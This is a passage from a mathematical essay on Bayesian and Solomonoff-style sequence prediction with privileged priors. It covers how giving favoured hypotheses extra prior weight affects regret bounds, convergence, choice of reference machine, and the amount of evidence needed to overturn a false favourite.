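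Hutter also suggests treating $y$ as data the agent has already seen, and predicting what follows the combined string $yx$. This is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian update on $y$ before the agent starts work, so the weights rise for hypotheses that would have predicted $y$. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one complex image of about a million bits. The general bound on future errors is about a million before the first copy arrives, but falls to a small constant after it, because the rest of the sequence is easy to describe once the image is known.

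This update removes all weight from any hypothesis that gave $y$ probability zero. Even if $y$ is wrong, the agent can still learn any pattern in $x$, because for every hypothesis $\nu$ there is another that predicts $y$ first and then follows $\nu$, and that hypothesis keeps nonzero weight. However, the agent may start with a strong expectation that the pattern is related to $y$.

If $y$ is finite, supplying it on an extra tape is a special case of changing the machine, because the designer can write $y$ into the machine's rules instead. The result is an ordinary universal machine with unusually short programs for anything connected with $y$.

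### Multiplying the weights

The last method multiplies each weight by a factor $f(\nu)$ and rescales:

$$w'(\nu)=\frac{f(\nu)\,w(\nu)}{\sum_{\nu'} f(\nu')\,w(\nu')}.$$

If the factor is $F$ for one favourite $\rho$ and 1 for everything else, and the old weights sum to one, a little algebra shows that this is mixing with

$$q=\frac{(F-1)\,w(\rho)}{1+(F-1)\,w(\rho)}.$$

In the toy example, "always 1" had a weight of 1/8, so $F=9$ gives $q=1/2$ and the same table as before. The factor $F$ is the change in the odds between the favourite and any rival, while $q$ measures how much weight the other hypotheses lose. The two can differ greatly in size. For example, multiplying a weight of $2^{-50}$ by a million takes less than a billionth of the total weight from the other hypotheses.

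A factor can also apply to a whole class, such as all hypotheses in which the agent's computer can be destroyed. Its members can be hard to recognise, because whether a program has a given kind of behaviour is in general undecidable. The best available test may eventually confirm every member but never finish on some non-members. Such a test is enough for raising weights, because a program that estimates a weight from below can start at the old value and increase it when the test confirms membership. It is not enough for lowering the weights of a disfavoured class, because an estimate from below must never decrease.

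Engineers can get a similar effect by choosing training data. Li and Teng describe a network that learns to predict sequences from many sources, each sampled with its own probability. If the network were expressive enough and perfectly trained, its predictions would equal those of a Bayesian mixture whose prior weights are the sampling probabilities. Sampling a favoured source more often would then increase its prior weight, and Li and Teng suggest doing this to protect important tasks that are rare in ordinary data. Their analysis assumes that each new weight is at most $C$ times the old one, for some fixed $C$.

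### Limits on the new weights

Each hypothesis must keep a positive weight, and the weights must have a finite sum. The sum can be infinite if $f$ is unbounded. For example, $f(\nu)=1/w(\nu)$ gives infinitely many hypotheses the same positive weight, so the weights cannot be rescaled to sum to one.

The new weights must also be lower semicomputable for the mixture to remain in the class of hypotheses it mixes. Exact rescaling can break this condition because the sum in the denominator is usually known only from below, and as the estimate of it grows, the estimate of each weight shrinks. If $f$ is itself lower semicomputable and never exceeds a known number $C$, the designer can avoid this problem by dividing by $C$ instead of the exact sum. The weights may then total less than one, but the predictions are the same because a constant factor cancels in the ratio $\xi'(xb)/\xi'(x)$. Young leaves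 weights unnormalised for the same reason in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

A mixture with positive weights dominates its members even if no program can approximate the weights, so its predictions still converge. However, the mixture may no longer be one of its own hypotheses, and there may be no procedure for approximating it from below.

Semicomputability also limits how much extra weight a simple rule can confer. Hutter uses a standard inequality to show that no simple, lower semicomputable prior can improve much on $2^{-K(\nu)}$. If $K(w')$ is the length of the shortest program for the new weights, then up to a constant factor

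$$w'(\nu)\le 2^{K(w')}\,2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Raising a hypothesis with a million-bit description to a weight of one half therefore requires a prior whose description is also about a million bits long. The designer has to put the information about the favoured hypothesis in $\rho$, the rules of the machine, $y$ or $f$. A brief general principle such as "prefer hypotheses about yourself" cannot give it that much weight unless the agent can also consult a description of itself.

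### Lowering a rival and deleting it

Setting $q=1$ or $f(\nu)=0$ deletes a rival instead of just lowering its weight, and the deletion is permanent because no evidence can raise a weight of zero. Hutter gives an example in which the zero is easy to overlook. Each ball in an urn is black or white, and a statistician who knows nothing about the proportion $\theta$ of black balls spreads belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The hypothesis "all the balls are black" is the single point $\theta=1$, so it starts with probability zero and still has probability zero after a million black balls and no white ones.

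The remedy is to put half of the prior on $\theta=1$ and spread the other half evenly as before, which is mixing with $q=1/2$. After $n$ black balls, the probability that all are black is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2},$$

or about 99 per cent after 100 balls. The statistician's forecasts change too. The even prior gives a probability of about one half that the next 100 balls will all be black, and the mixed prior gives 99.5 per cent. If a white ball appears, the favoured hypothesis drops to zero and the statistician's beliefs become exactly those that the even prior would have produced. In this case the extra weight does no lasting harm when it is wrong, because the favourite makes a prediction that one observation can refute.

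### The same predictor with different weights

The weight of a hypothesis depends on both the predictor and how one writes the mixture down. Consider the hypotheses "always 0", "always 1" and "repeat the first toss", in which the result of one fair coin toss repeats forever. One mixture gives the first two a weight of 1/2 each and leaves out the third. Another gives all three a weight of 1/3. These mixtures are the same predictor, because both assign probability 1/2 to an unbroken run of 0s, 1/2 to an unbroken run of 1s, and zero to everything else.

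After the first bit is a 1, the designers disagree about what the agent believes. With the shorter list, the agent is certain of "always 1". With the longer list, it gives "always 1" a posterior weight of 2/3 and "repeat the first toss" 1/3, and no later observation will change these weights. Both lists produce the same forecasts, so a designer who cares only about prediction can ignore the difference, but one who wants the agent to identify the true hypothesis must specify which list the weights refer to.

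Universal mixtures always have this ambiguity, because the list contains every lower semicomputable hypothesis, including averages of other hypotheses, the mixture $\xi$ itself and every other universal mixture. Removing a single hypothesis therefore does not stop the agent from learning to make the same predictions. If the designer removes "always 1" but leaves "repeat the first toss", the agent will still learn to predict an endless run of 1s. To prevent this, the designer would have to remove every hypothesis that dominates "always 1".

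The dominance constant, the largest $c$ for which $\xi(x)\ge c\,\nu(x)$ holds for all $x$, is a more stable measure because it depends only on the predictor. No list can give $\nu$ a weight above it. For "always 1" in the example, the constant is 1/2. The shorter list gives "always 1" exactly this weight, and the longer list gives it less.

Splitting a hypothesis into several versions can increase its total weight if the prior treats all cases alike. Hutter gives the example of dividing the balls that are not black into white and coloured. An even prior over the proportions of the three groups then favours low proportions of black balls, instead of treating all proportions of black equally. Weights based on $2^{-K}$ are more robust, since simple regroupings change them by at most a constant factor.

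Wood and colleagues also found predictors that dominate every hypothesis in the class but are not universal mixtures under any list of weights. Every universal mixture includes programs that stop, so at each step it assigns some probability to no further bit arriving. One can alter such a mixture so that the first bit is certain to arrive, with equal chances of 0 and 1. The altered predictor is no longer a Solomonoff prior, because no universal machine produces it, but it still dominates every hypothesis in the class, which is enough to guarantee convergence. Wood and colleagues left open whether Solomonoff priors have advantages over other dominant predictors.

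### Is any prior neutral?

A hypothesis has "extra" weight only relative to a baseline. If no universal machine is a better choice of reference machine than any other, a privileged prior is just the ordinary prior of a different machine, and there may be no fact about which hypotheses it privileges.

Many theorists regard the choice of universal machine as unimportant because it makes only a constant difference, and *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) calls it usually irrelevant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it is the same on every universal machine. One such prediction is that after a long enough run of 1s, another 1 becomes almost certain. By this standard, giving favoured hypotheses a share of the prior weight below one changes none of the theory's predictions, because the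 resulting mixture belongs to some other universal machine.

The standard leaves out most of what a designer needs to know, such as what the agent will expect tomorrow. Müller points out that work in artificial intelligence and physics often concerns short strings, for which the constants matter. Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than the typical translation program between machines. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge before the data, so that the string is long and "reasonable" machines agree on how it continues. But much of this argument depends on which machines count as "reasonable". Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can distribute their probability in any way over the strings of a given finite length, so some universal machine has a short program that outputs all of science followed by nonsense.

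Sterkenburg reports that for any two Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. These sequences have probability zero if a computable process generates the data, so they don't contradict the convergence theorem. But the claim that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run holds only under the assumption that the data come from such a process.

Sterkenburg takes the opposite view, that every prior expresses an assumption about the world. He thinks arguments that one universal machine is more natural than the rest "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". Appealing to practical approximations does not help either, because any existing prediction program counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and resource limits.

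Ebtekar and colleagues use an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range to illustrate why prediction needs an assumption. Suppose we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict its value at 0. These observations fit $19^{16}$ functions, with equally many for each of the 19 possible values at 0. Unless we prefer some functions to others, the data give us no reason to predict one value over another. We cannot get this preference from experience with earlier problems, because learning from them is also a prediction problem and needs a preference too.

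They conclude that one should give up on absolute simplicity and favour whatever is accessible from one's own vantage point. For the self-hypothesis, this means that an agent able to read its own source code should start with a prior that gives short descriptions to hypotheses about that code, and that ignoring the code needs a justification. The argument is persuasive for information the agent has, but it doesn't support adding weight to a claim that the designer merely hopes is true.

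### Averaging over machines

Another way to avoid choosing a machine is to average over all of them. Müller tried to find the right average by letting universal machines emulate one another at random. In his example, the machine with the built-in string can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate it, which suggests that unnatural machines should be hard to emulate. If the process settled into stable proportions in the long run, these could serve as the machines' weights. Müller proved that it never does, because there are chains of machines in which each one emulates the next with a probability that approaches one, and the process can keep moving along such a chain forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable proportions. But if one such set is acceptable, so is the set obtained by relabelling all the output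 strings, and different strings count as simple under the two sets.

In August 2026 Young proposed a version that doesn't look for a unique average. Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction gives each universal machine $U_i$ a weight $\mathcal H(U_i)$, and predicts with

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x),$$

where $P_{U_i}$ is the Solomonoff prior of that machine. The purpose is to model learning from a collection of separate sequences, as when a language model trains on documents. After each sequence, the weight of a machine is multiplied by the probability it gave to that sequence.

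Young proved that these averages are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors. Averaging over machines always gives the prior of some single machine, and every Solomonoff prior can be written as such an average. One half of the proof is close to the mixing lemma. If a list contains a universal mixture with positive weight, then everything inside that mixture has positive weight too. For the other half, Young starts with any Solomonoff prior $\xi$ and any average $P$. Since $P$ is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, a small part of it can be split off:

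$$\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi''+\delta P,$$

where $\xi''$ is another universal mixture. This writes $\xi$ as an average with nearly all its weight on one machine.

By the theorem, averaging over all machines gives the same set of priors as averaging over only universal machines. The inability of any program to decide whether a machine is universal therefore doesn't affect which priors can result.

It also shows that data can correct a poor choice of machine. If the machine that generated the dataset started with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the average loses less than 100 bits in total compared with that machine, however many sequences there are. Over 10,000 sequences, this is less than a hundredth of a bit per sequence.

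However, the average is not a neutral starting point. Young acknowledges that it depends on $\mathcal H$ just as Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. $\mathcal H$ can put nearly all its weight on a single machine, including Müller's machine with the built-in string, so averaging alone does not rule out any bias. A designer still has to choose a reference mixture $\xi$, and a favoured share $q$ is well defined only relative to that choice.

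## What extra weight costs in prediction

When a designer gives one hypothesis extra weight, its rivals lose weight, and if one of them is true, the agent predicts worse for a while. Logarithmic loss measures how much worse. If the agent gave probability $p$ to the bit that appeared, its loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The loss is zero when $p = 1$, 1 bit when $p = 1/2$, and about 10 bits when $p = 1/1000$. The probabilities at each step multiply to $\xi(x)$, so the losses add up to $\log_2(1/\xi(x))$. The regret against a hypothesis is this total minus the hypothesis's own total loss on the same bits.

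### The bound on regret

Sterkenburg proves the basic bound in one line. A mixture dominates each of its members, so $\xi(x)\ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, and therefore

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}=\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

If a hypothesis $\nu$ starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture's total log loss never exceeds that of $\nu$ by more than 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. The bound holds on every string, not just on average, and it doesn't assume that $\nu$ is true.

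Bayes' rule also gives the exact regret. Rearranging the formula for the posterior weight produces

$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)}=\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid x)}{w(\nu)}.$$

The regret against a hypothesis, in bits, is the number of times its weight has doubled. If its weight has risen from 1/1,000 to nearly 1, the regret is close to its upper bound of about 10 bits. If its weight levels off at one third because other hypotheses predict equally well, the regret levels off at about 8.4 bits. The regret therefore approaches its bound only if the agent identifies the hypothesis as well as learning to predict like it.

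### The price of a favoured share

Now give a favourite $\rho$ a share $q$ of the prior, so that $\xi'=(1-q)\,\xi+q\,\rho$. Leaving out the last term gives $\xi'(x)\ge(1-q)\,\xi(x)$. On every string, then, the privileged mixture loses at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

bits more than the original mixture. The bound on its regret against a hypothesis that is not a favourite rises by the same amount, from $\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$ to $\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}+\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$.

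| Favoured share $q$ | Share left for the original mixture | Greatest extra loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1/100 | 6.6 |
| 0.999 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| $1-10^{-6}$ | 1/1,000,000 | 20 |

The price rises slowly because each extra bit pays for halving what is left. It becomes infinite only at $q=1$.

A two-hypothesis example shows how an agent incurs this loss. The agent gives "always 1" a weight of 0.999 and "fair coin" a weight of 0.001, and the coin is the truth. If the first toss is a 0, which the agent gave a probability of 0.0005, the agent loses about 11 bits and the true hypothesis loses 1. The 0 rules out "always 1", so the agent's predictions match the true hypothesis from then on, and its total regret is about 10 bits. If some 1s come first, the agent does better than the true hypothesis by nearly a bit on each, but it loses correspondingly more on the first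 0, so the total regret is the same.

### From lost bits to wrong probabilities

Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem limits how often the agent's probabilities will be badly wrong, which a designer may care about more than bits. Thirty years later, Solomonoff restated the theorem with an explicit constant in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*. The expected squared errors in the probability of a 1 add up to at most $\frac12\ln\frac1w$, where $w$ is the weight of the true source. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, writes the same limit as $\frac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source.

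A later version uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$h_t=\sum_{b}\left(\sqrt{\xi(b\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\mu(b\mid x_{<t})}\right)^2.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the observations before step $t$. A squared distance of 0.01 is roughly the gap between a forecast of 60 per cent and a true probability of 50 per cent, or between a forecast of 99 per cent and a true probability of 100 per cent.

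The theorem follows from the regret bound. If $\mu$ generates the data, the expected regret is a sum of one non-negative term per step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d_t$ between the true and the predicted probabilities. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, uses the fact that $h_t\le d_t$. The expected total of the distances is therefore at most the bound on the regret:

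$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E[h_t]\le\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf E[d_t]\le\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The logarithm is natural here, so one bit counts as $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Every step with $h_t\ge\varepsilon$ uses up at least $\varepsilon$ of this total. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, each bit adds about 69 steps to the limit. The four favoured shares in the table add about 69, 461, 691 and 1,382 steps. (Papers differ in what they call $\varepsilon$. Hutter counts errors of more than $\varepsilon$ in the probability itself, and so divides by $\varepsilon^2$.)

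An expected number can hide rare disasters, but here they are very unlikely. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, proved this with a third distribution $R$. At each step, $R$ gives each bit a probability proportional to $\sqrt{\mu\,\xi}$, the geometric mean of the true and the predicted probabilities. Before rescaling, these means add up to at most $e^{-h_t/2}$, so rescaling them to sum to one multiplies them by at least $e^{h_t/2}$. Over $n$ steps, dominance gives

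$$R(x_{1:n})\ \ge\ \sqrt{\mu(x_{1:n})\,\xi(x_{1:n})}\;e^{\frac12\sum_t h_t}\ \ge\ \sqrt{w}\;\mu(x_{1:n})\,e^{\frac12\sum_t h_t}.$$

The probabilities $R(x_{1:n})$ of all strings of length $n$ sum to one, so the expected value of $e^{\frac12\sum h_t}$ is at most $1/\sqrt w$. The total distance therefore exceeds $\ln\frac1w+c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the chance of 1,000 bad steps beyond the limit is below 0.7 per cent, and the chance of 2,000 is below 0.005 per cent.

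Total divergence has a heavier tail than total Hellinger distance. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, illustrate this with a fair coin and a heavily weighted hypothesis, "always 1". If that hypothesis has a weight of 0.999, the divergences add up to 10 bits on average. But one time in 1,024 the coin starts with ten 1s, and the divergences then add up to about 77 bits by the eleventh toss, because each 1 makes the agent more confident in the wrong hypothesis. They also prove that a total far above the average is unlikely, though their bound is looser than the one for Hellinger distance.

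### The cost in wrong guesses

Suppose the agent always guesses the next bit to be the one it finds more probable. If the sequence is deterministic, the agent guesses wrong only when it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability it gives the whole sequence, and by dominance that probability can never fall below $w$. As Leike notes, the agent can make at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. A favoured share of 0.999 raises this limit by about 10 mistakes.

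Even a predictor that knows the truth makes mistakes on a noisy source. Hutter's bound on the extra mistakes grows with the square root of the number that this informed predictor makes. Leike shows that this worst case occurs only when the true probabilities are close to one half, where guessing the less likely bit adds little to the expected number of mistakes. If the true probabilities always stay at least $\varepsilon$ away from one half, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most $\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1w$. For a source that always makes one bit at least 60 per cent likely, each bit of regret raises this limit by about 7 mistakes, and a favoured share of 0.999 raises it by about 69.

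### Every fixed share below one converges

These bounds on the total error grow as the favoured share $q$ approaches one, but they stay finite for every $q$ below one, and a finite total forces the errors towards zero. The predictions of an agent that passively predicts a computable source therefore converge for any fixed $q$ below one.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem gives a more general reason. It requires absolute continuity, meaning that every event the agent considers impossible must also have probability zero under the truth. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states that the agent's probabilities for the entire future then converge to the true ones, with probability one under the truth. The theorem covers claims about the infinite future as well as the next bit. In Leike's example, an agent that observes only finitely many ravens at any time comes to believe that all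 ravens are black, if the true distribution makes this certain.

If $\xi'$ gives an event probability zero, then so does $\xi$, because $\xi'\ge(1-q)\,\xi$ for events as well as strings. Since $\xi$ dominates $\mu$, $\mu$ also gives the event probability zero. So if the original mixture satisfies the condition, the privileged version does too, for any favoured share $q<1$.

Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than dominance. For example, suppose a predictor treats a fair coin correctly except during an unbroken run of 1s, when its probability for the run falls below the true one by a factor that grows without limit. It doesn't dominate "fair coin", but the theorem still applies because an endless run of 1s has probability zero. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the limits in bits and steps come from dominance.

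The true source need not be in the mixture. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* considers a source whose total divergence from some member $\hat\mu$ of the mixture never exceeds a constant $c$. The limit on the total error is then $\ln\frac{1}{w(\hat\mu)}+c$. Extra weight on the favoured hypotheses still adds $\ln\frac1{1-q}$ to this limit, because that term comes from comparing two mixtures and does not depend on what generates the data.

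However, these results assume that the designer sets the share once and then lets evidence change it. Suppose instead that the agent gives the favourite a share $q$ of every forecast, whatever has happened so far. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) calls a combination with such fixed weights an elementwise mixture and gives a bound on its regret that grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the favourite is "always 1", the sequence is all 0s and $q$ is one half, the agent never gives the next 0 a probability above one half. It therefore loses at least 1 bit at every step, whereas it would lose at most 1 extra bit in total if evidence could change the share.

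Convergence with probability one also allows for exceptions, and Hutter and Muchnik constructed a random-looking sequence on which one universal mixture never converges.

### What the favourite gains

So far the favourite has been wrong. If it is right, the saving can be far larger than the price. Suppose that a self-hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe and so has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. With a favoured share of one half, its weight rises to just over one half:

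| If the truth is | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|
| The self-hypothesis | 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| A rival with a 20-bit description | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| A rival with a 1,000-bit description | 1,000 bits | 1,001 bits |

For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the expected number of bad steps falls from about 69,000 to 69 if the self-hypothesis is true, and rises by 69 if any rival is true. The drop is large because the designer has supplied 1,000 bits of information that the agent might otherwise have had to learn from its observations.

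The agent may not save all 999 bits, because a simpler hypothesis might already have predicted the same observations before the change. For example, favouring the anvil hypothesis does not improve predictions before the impact.

A designer who doesn't know which version of the self-hypothesis is right can divide the share among several. With $N$ equal favourites, each receives $q/N$, and the bound for each becomes

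$$\log_2\frac1q+\log_2 N.$$

If 1,024 possible wiring diagrams share the favoured weight equally, the bound for each is 10 bits higher than for a single favourite, or 11 bits in total when $q=1/2$. With a million versions, the increase would be about 20 bits. The bound for each rival still rises by only 1 bit, because that rise depends on the favourites' total share and not on how many favourites divide it.

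The list of favourites can even be infinite if the shares shrink along it. The numbers $\frac{1}{j(j+1)}$ for $j=1,2,3,\ldots$ add up to one, so the designer can give favourite number $j$ a share of $\frac{q}{j(j+1)}$. The penalty for the millionth favourite is then about 40 bits on top of $\log_2\frac1q$, much less than the 1,000 bits it might have been without any extra weight.

### Choosing the share

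The best share for prediction depends on how likely it is that a favourite is true. Suppose that the designer has a single favourite and gives it credence $p$. Its bound is about $\log_2\frac1q$ if it is true, and the rivals pay up to $\log_2\frac1{1-q}$ if it is false. Weighted by the designer's credence, the average is

$$p\log_2\frac1q+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-q}.$$

The average is smallest at $q=p$, where the designer builds in exactly the confidence they have. With several favourites, $p$ is the designer's credence that one of them is true. The same reasoning applies to dividing the share among them, so a favourite that the designer thinks is twice as likely as another should get twice as much weight.

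Choosing a share $q$ other than $p$ adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the credences $(p,1-p)$ and the weights $(q,1-q)$. The regret bound has the same form. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* writes the regret of a Bayesian mixture as the divergence between the best weights in hindsight and the weights used. The best weights in hindsight are all on a single hypothesis, so the divergence is $\ln\frac1w$, where $w$ is the weight the mixture gave that hypothesis. A designer without hindsight can only use credences in place of those best weights.

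Take a credence of 90 per cent in a favourite with a 1,000-bit description:

| Favoured share $q$ | Average cost, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 (no extra weight) | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 |
| $1-10^{-6}$ | 2.0 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from giving the favourite a substantial share, and the exact size of that share matters little. If a designer is 90 per cent sure of the favourite, setting $q=0.999$ instead of $q=0.9$ adds only about half a bit to the average loss. Prediction loss therefore does little to discourage a designer from favouring a hypothesis too strongly. A share of one half gives an average loss of 1 bit whatever the credence $p$, so it suits a designer who can't put a number on $p$.

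Solomonoff similarly believed that a reference machine with all the relevant knowledge built in would probably give the best possible estimates. The calculation above adds the condition that the weight should match how sure the designer is of that knowledge.

### Predictors that commit to one hypothesis

The bound on prediction error grows with $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the true hypothesis's prior weight, only because the agent averages over all its hypotheses. The minimum description length (MDL) method uses one hypothesis at a time, and according to *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, its bounds are exponentially worse, growing with $1/w$ instead. Giving favoured hypotheses a 0.999 share of the prior adds about 10 bits to the bound for averaging, but multiplies the MDL bound by 1,000.

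For example, suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses with almost equal prior weights. The true one predicts all 0s. Each of the others predicts all 0s except for a 1 at step $i$, with $i$ running from 1 to 1,023. The weights decrease slightly as $i$ increases, and the true hypothesis has the least weight. A predictor that follows the heaviest surviving hypothesis wrongly predicts a 1 at each of the first 1,023 steps. The full mixture gives a 1 very little probability at the early steps, because only one of the many remaining hypotheses predicts it. It loses about 10 bits in total and guesses wrongly at most once.

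*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* reports that such linear bounds are sharp and concludes that users of the method need to choose the prior with some care. An engineer who approximates a privileged mixture by keeping only its best hypothesis needs to take the same care.

A similar factor appears when the agent has to know how accurate it is. It can't calculate the distance $h_t$ because it doesn't know $\mu$, but Lattimore and colleagues construct an upper limit that it can calculate from its prior and its observations, and that holds at every step with high probability. This limit also goes to zero, but the guarantee on its total is proportional to $1/w$, apart from slowly growing terms. Calculating the limit also requires a value for the weight of the true hypothesis, which is easy to get when there are finitely many hypotheses with equal weights. An agent with a strongly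 privileged prior may therefore predict well long before it can confirm that its predictions are accurate.

### Short lives and late errors

Convergence describes what happens over an endless sequence of observations, but real agents make only finitely many. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit for $\varepsilon=0.01$ is about 69,000 bad steps. An agent that makes one observation per second takes 19 hours to make that many observations, while one that makes one per day takes 190 years. A favoured share of $1-10^{-6}$ adds 23 minutes for the first agent and nearly four years for the second. If the constant is large, a short-lived agent may never make enough observations to offset it.

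The lifetime therefore sets a practical limit on the share even though convergence does not. Suppose that the agent will make $T$ observations and that the designer accepts an average extra loss of at most $b$ bits per observation if the favourite is false. The price guarantees this if $\log_2\frac1{1-q}\le bT$, or

$$q\le 1-2^{-bT}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the share can be as high as 0.999 for an agent that runs for 1,000 steps, but should be no more than one half for an agent that runs for 100.

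These limits describe the worst case and are poor forecasts of actual results. In the example where a fair coin competes with "always 1" at a share of 0.999, the theorem allows an expected 691 bad steps, but the average is only two, because the first 0 rules out the favourite. A favourite that resembles the truth more closely takes longer to rule out. Hutter shows that the bounds on mistakes cannot be improved for some sets of hypotheses and weights, so no general theorem can guarantee the better result.

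The limit on total error also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. Solomonoff imagines asking a system questions about algebra until it makes few errors, then switching to linguistics. The errors return because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, and this longer description set a larger limit on total error from the start.

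Something similar happens on very simple sequences. Hutter and Muchnik note that after a run of 0s, the probability that a universal mixture gives to a 1 at step $n$ is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. Round numbers such as a billion have short programs and so a low $K(n)$, so the mixture gives a 1 a higher probability at those steps than at the steps around them.

With a privileged prior, the extra prediction error may therefore come late. A favoured hypothesis that agrees with the truth for a million observations and then differs adds no error during those observations. It still has its original advantage in weight at the next observation, and all the extra error may occur there.

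## How much evidence overturns a favoured hypothesis

An agent can predict well long before it abandons a favoured hypothesis that is false. The bounds on loss limit the total loss this hypothesis can cause, but they don't determine when the true hypothesis gains more weight than the false one. That depends on how much their predictions of the data differ. It can take a few hundred observations or more than any agent will ever make, and sometimes it never happens.

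### Counting evidence in bits

Let $\rho$ be the favourite and $\mu$ the truth. Dividing one posterior weight by the other cancels the mixture $\xi(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum:

$$\log_2\frac{w(\rho\mid x_{1:n})}{w(\mu\mid x_{1:n})}=\log_2\frac{w(\rho)}{w(\mu)}-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\rho(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The left side is the favourite's current lead in bits. The right side is its initial lead $L$ under the prior, minus the evidence against it so far. An observation that was twice as probable under the truth as under the favourite reduces the lead by one bit. Multiplying the favourite's prior weight by a million adds about 20 bits to $L$ and does not change the sum.

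If the observations are independent and identically distributed under both hypotheses, every term in the sum has the same average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $d$ between the truth and the favourite. The lead then shrinks by $d$ bits per observation on average, and the odds become even after about

$$\frac{L}{d}\ \text{observations.}$$

Suppose the favoured hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and it starts 100 bits ahead of a rival, which is odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1. The coin is biased, and the rival hypothesis specifies its bias correctly.

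| True chance of heads | Evidence per toss, in bits | Average number of tosses to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 190 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 3,400 |
| 0.51 | 0.00029 | 350,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.0000029 | 35 million |

For a small bias $\delta$, the evidence per toss is about $2.9\,\delta^2$ bits, so a bias one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many tosses to detect. The prior odds matter much less, since squaring them, from $10^{30}$ to $10^{60}$, only doubles the number of tosses needed. If a designer multiplies the favoured hypothesis's weight by a million, the agent needs about 690 more tosses when the true chance is 0.6, and about 7 million more when it is 0.501.

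These figures are averages. For the 0.6 coin, the standard deviation is about 580 tosses, so roughly two thirds of runs reach even odds between toss 2,900 and toss 4,000.

### Why no other method is much faster

The large prior lead that makes the agent wait 35 million tosses also protects it from bad luck. If the coin is fair, a freak run of heads could make the biased hypothesis look better, but the lead makes it very unlikely that the agent will be fooled.

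*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the fact that the posterior odds against a true hypothesis form a martingale, which means that their expected value after the next observation equals their present value. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality then implies that the odds ever reach $u$ times their starting value with probability at most $1/u$. If a true favourite starts with a 100-bit lead, the odds against it must grow by a factor of $2^{100}$ to overturn it, so the chance of this is at most $2^{-100}$, however long the tossing continues. The same argument applies to all the rivals combined, so if a true favourite starts with a weight of 0.999, the chance that the rest of the mixture ever matches its weight is at most 1 in 999.

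Any procedure that offers this protection must wait about as long. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, consider tests that reject a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$ and are certain to reject a false one eventually. They prove that for independent, identically distributed data the average time to rejection, $\mathbf E[\tau]$, satisfies

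$$\mathbf E[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{d},$$

with the logarithm and $d$ in the same units. With $\alpha=2^{-100}$ and a true chance of heads of 0.6, this is the same 3,400 tosses as in the table. Bayesian updating exceeds the minimum by no more than about nine tosses, because the toss that brings the odds level can overshoot by at most 0.26 bits.

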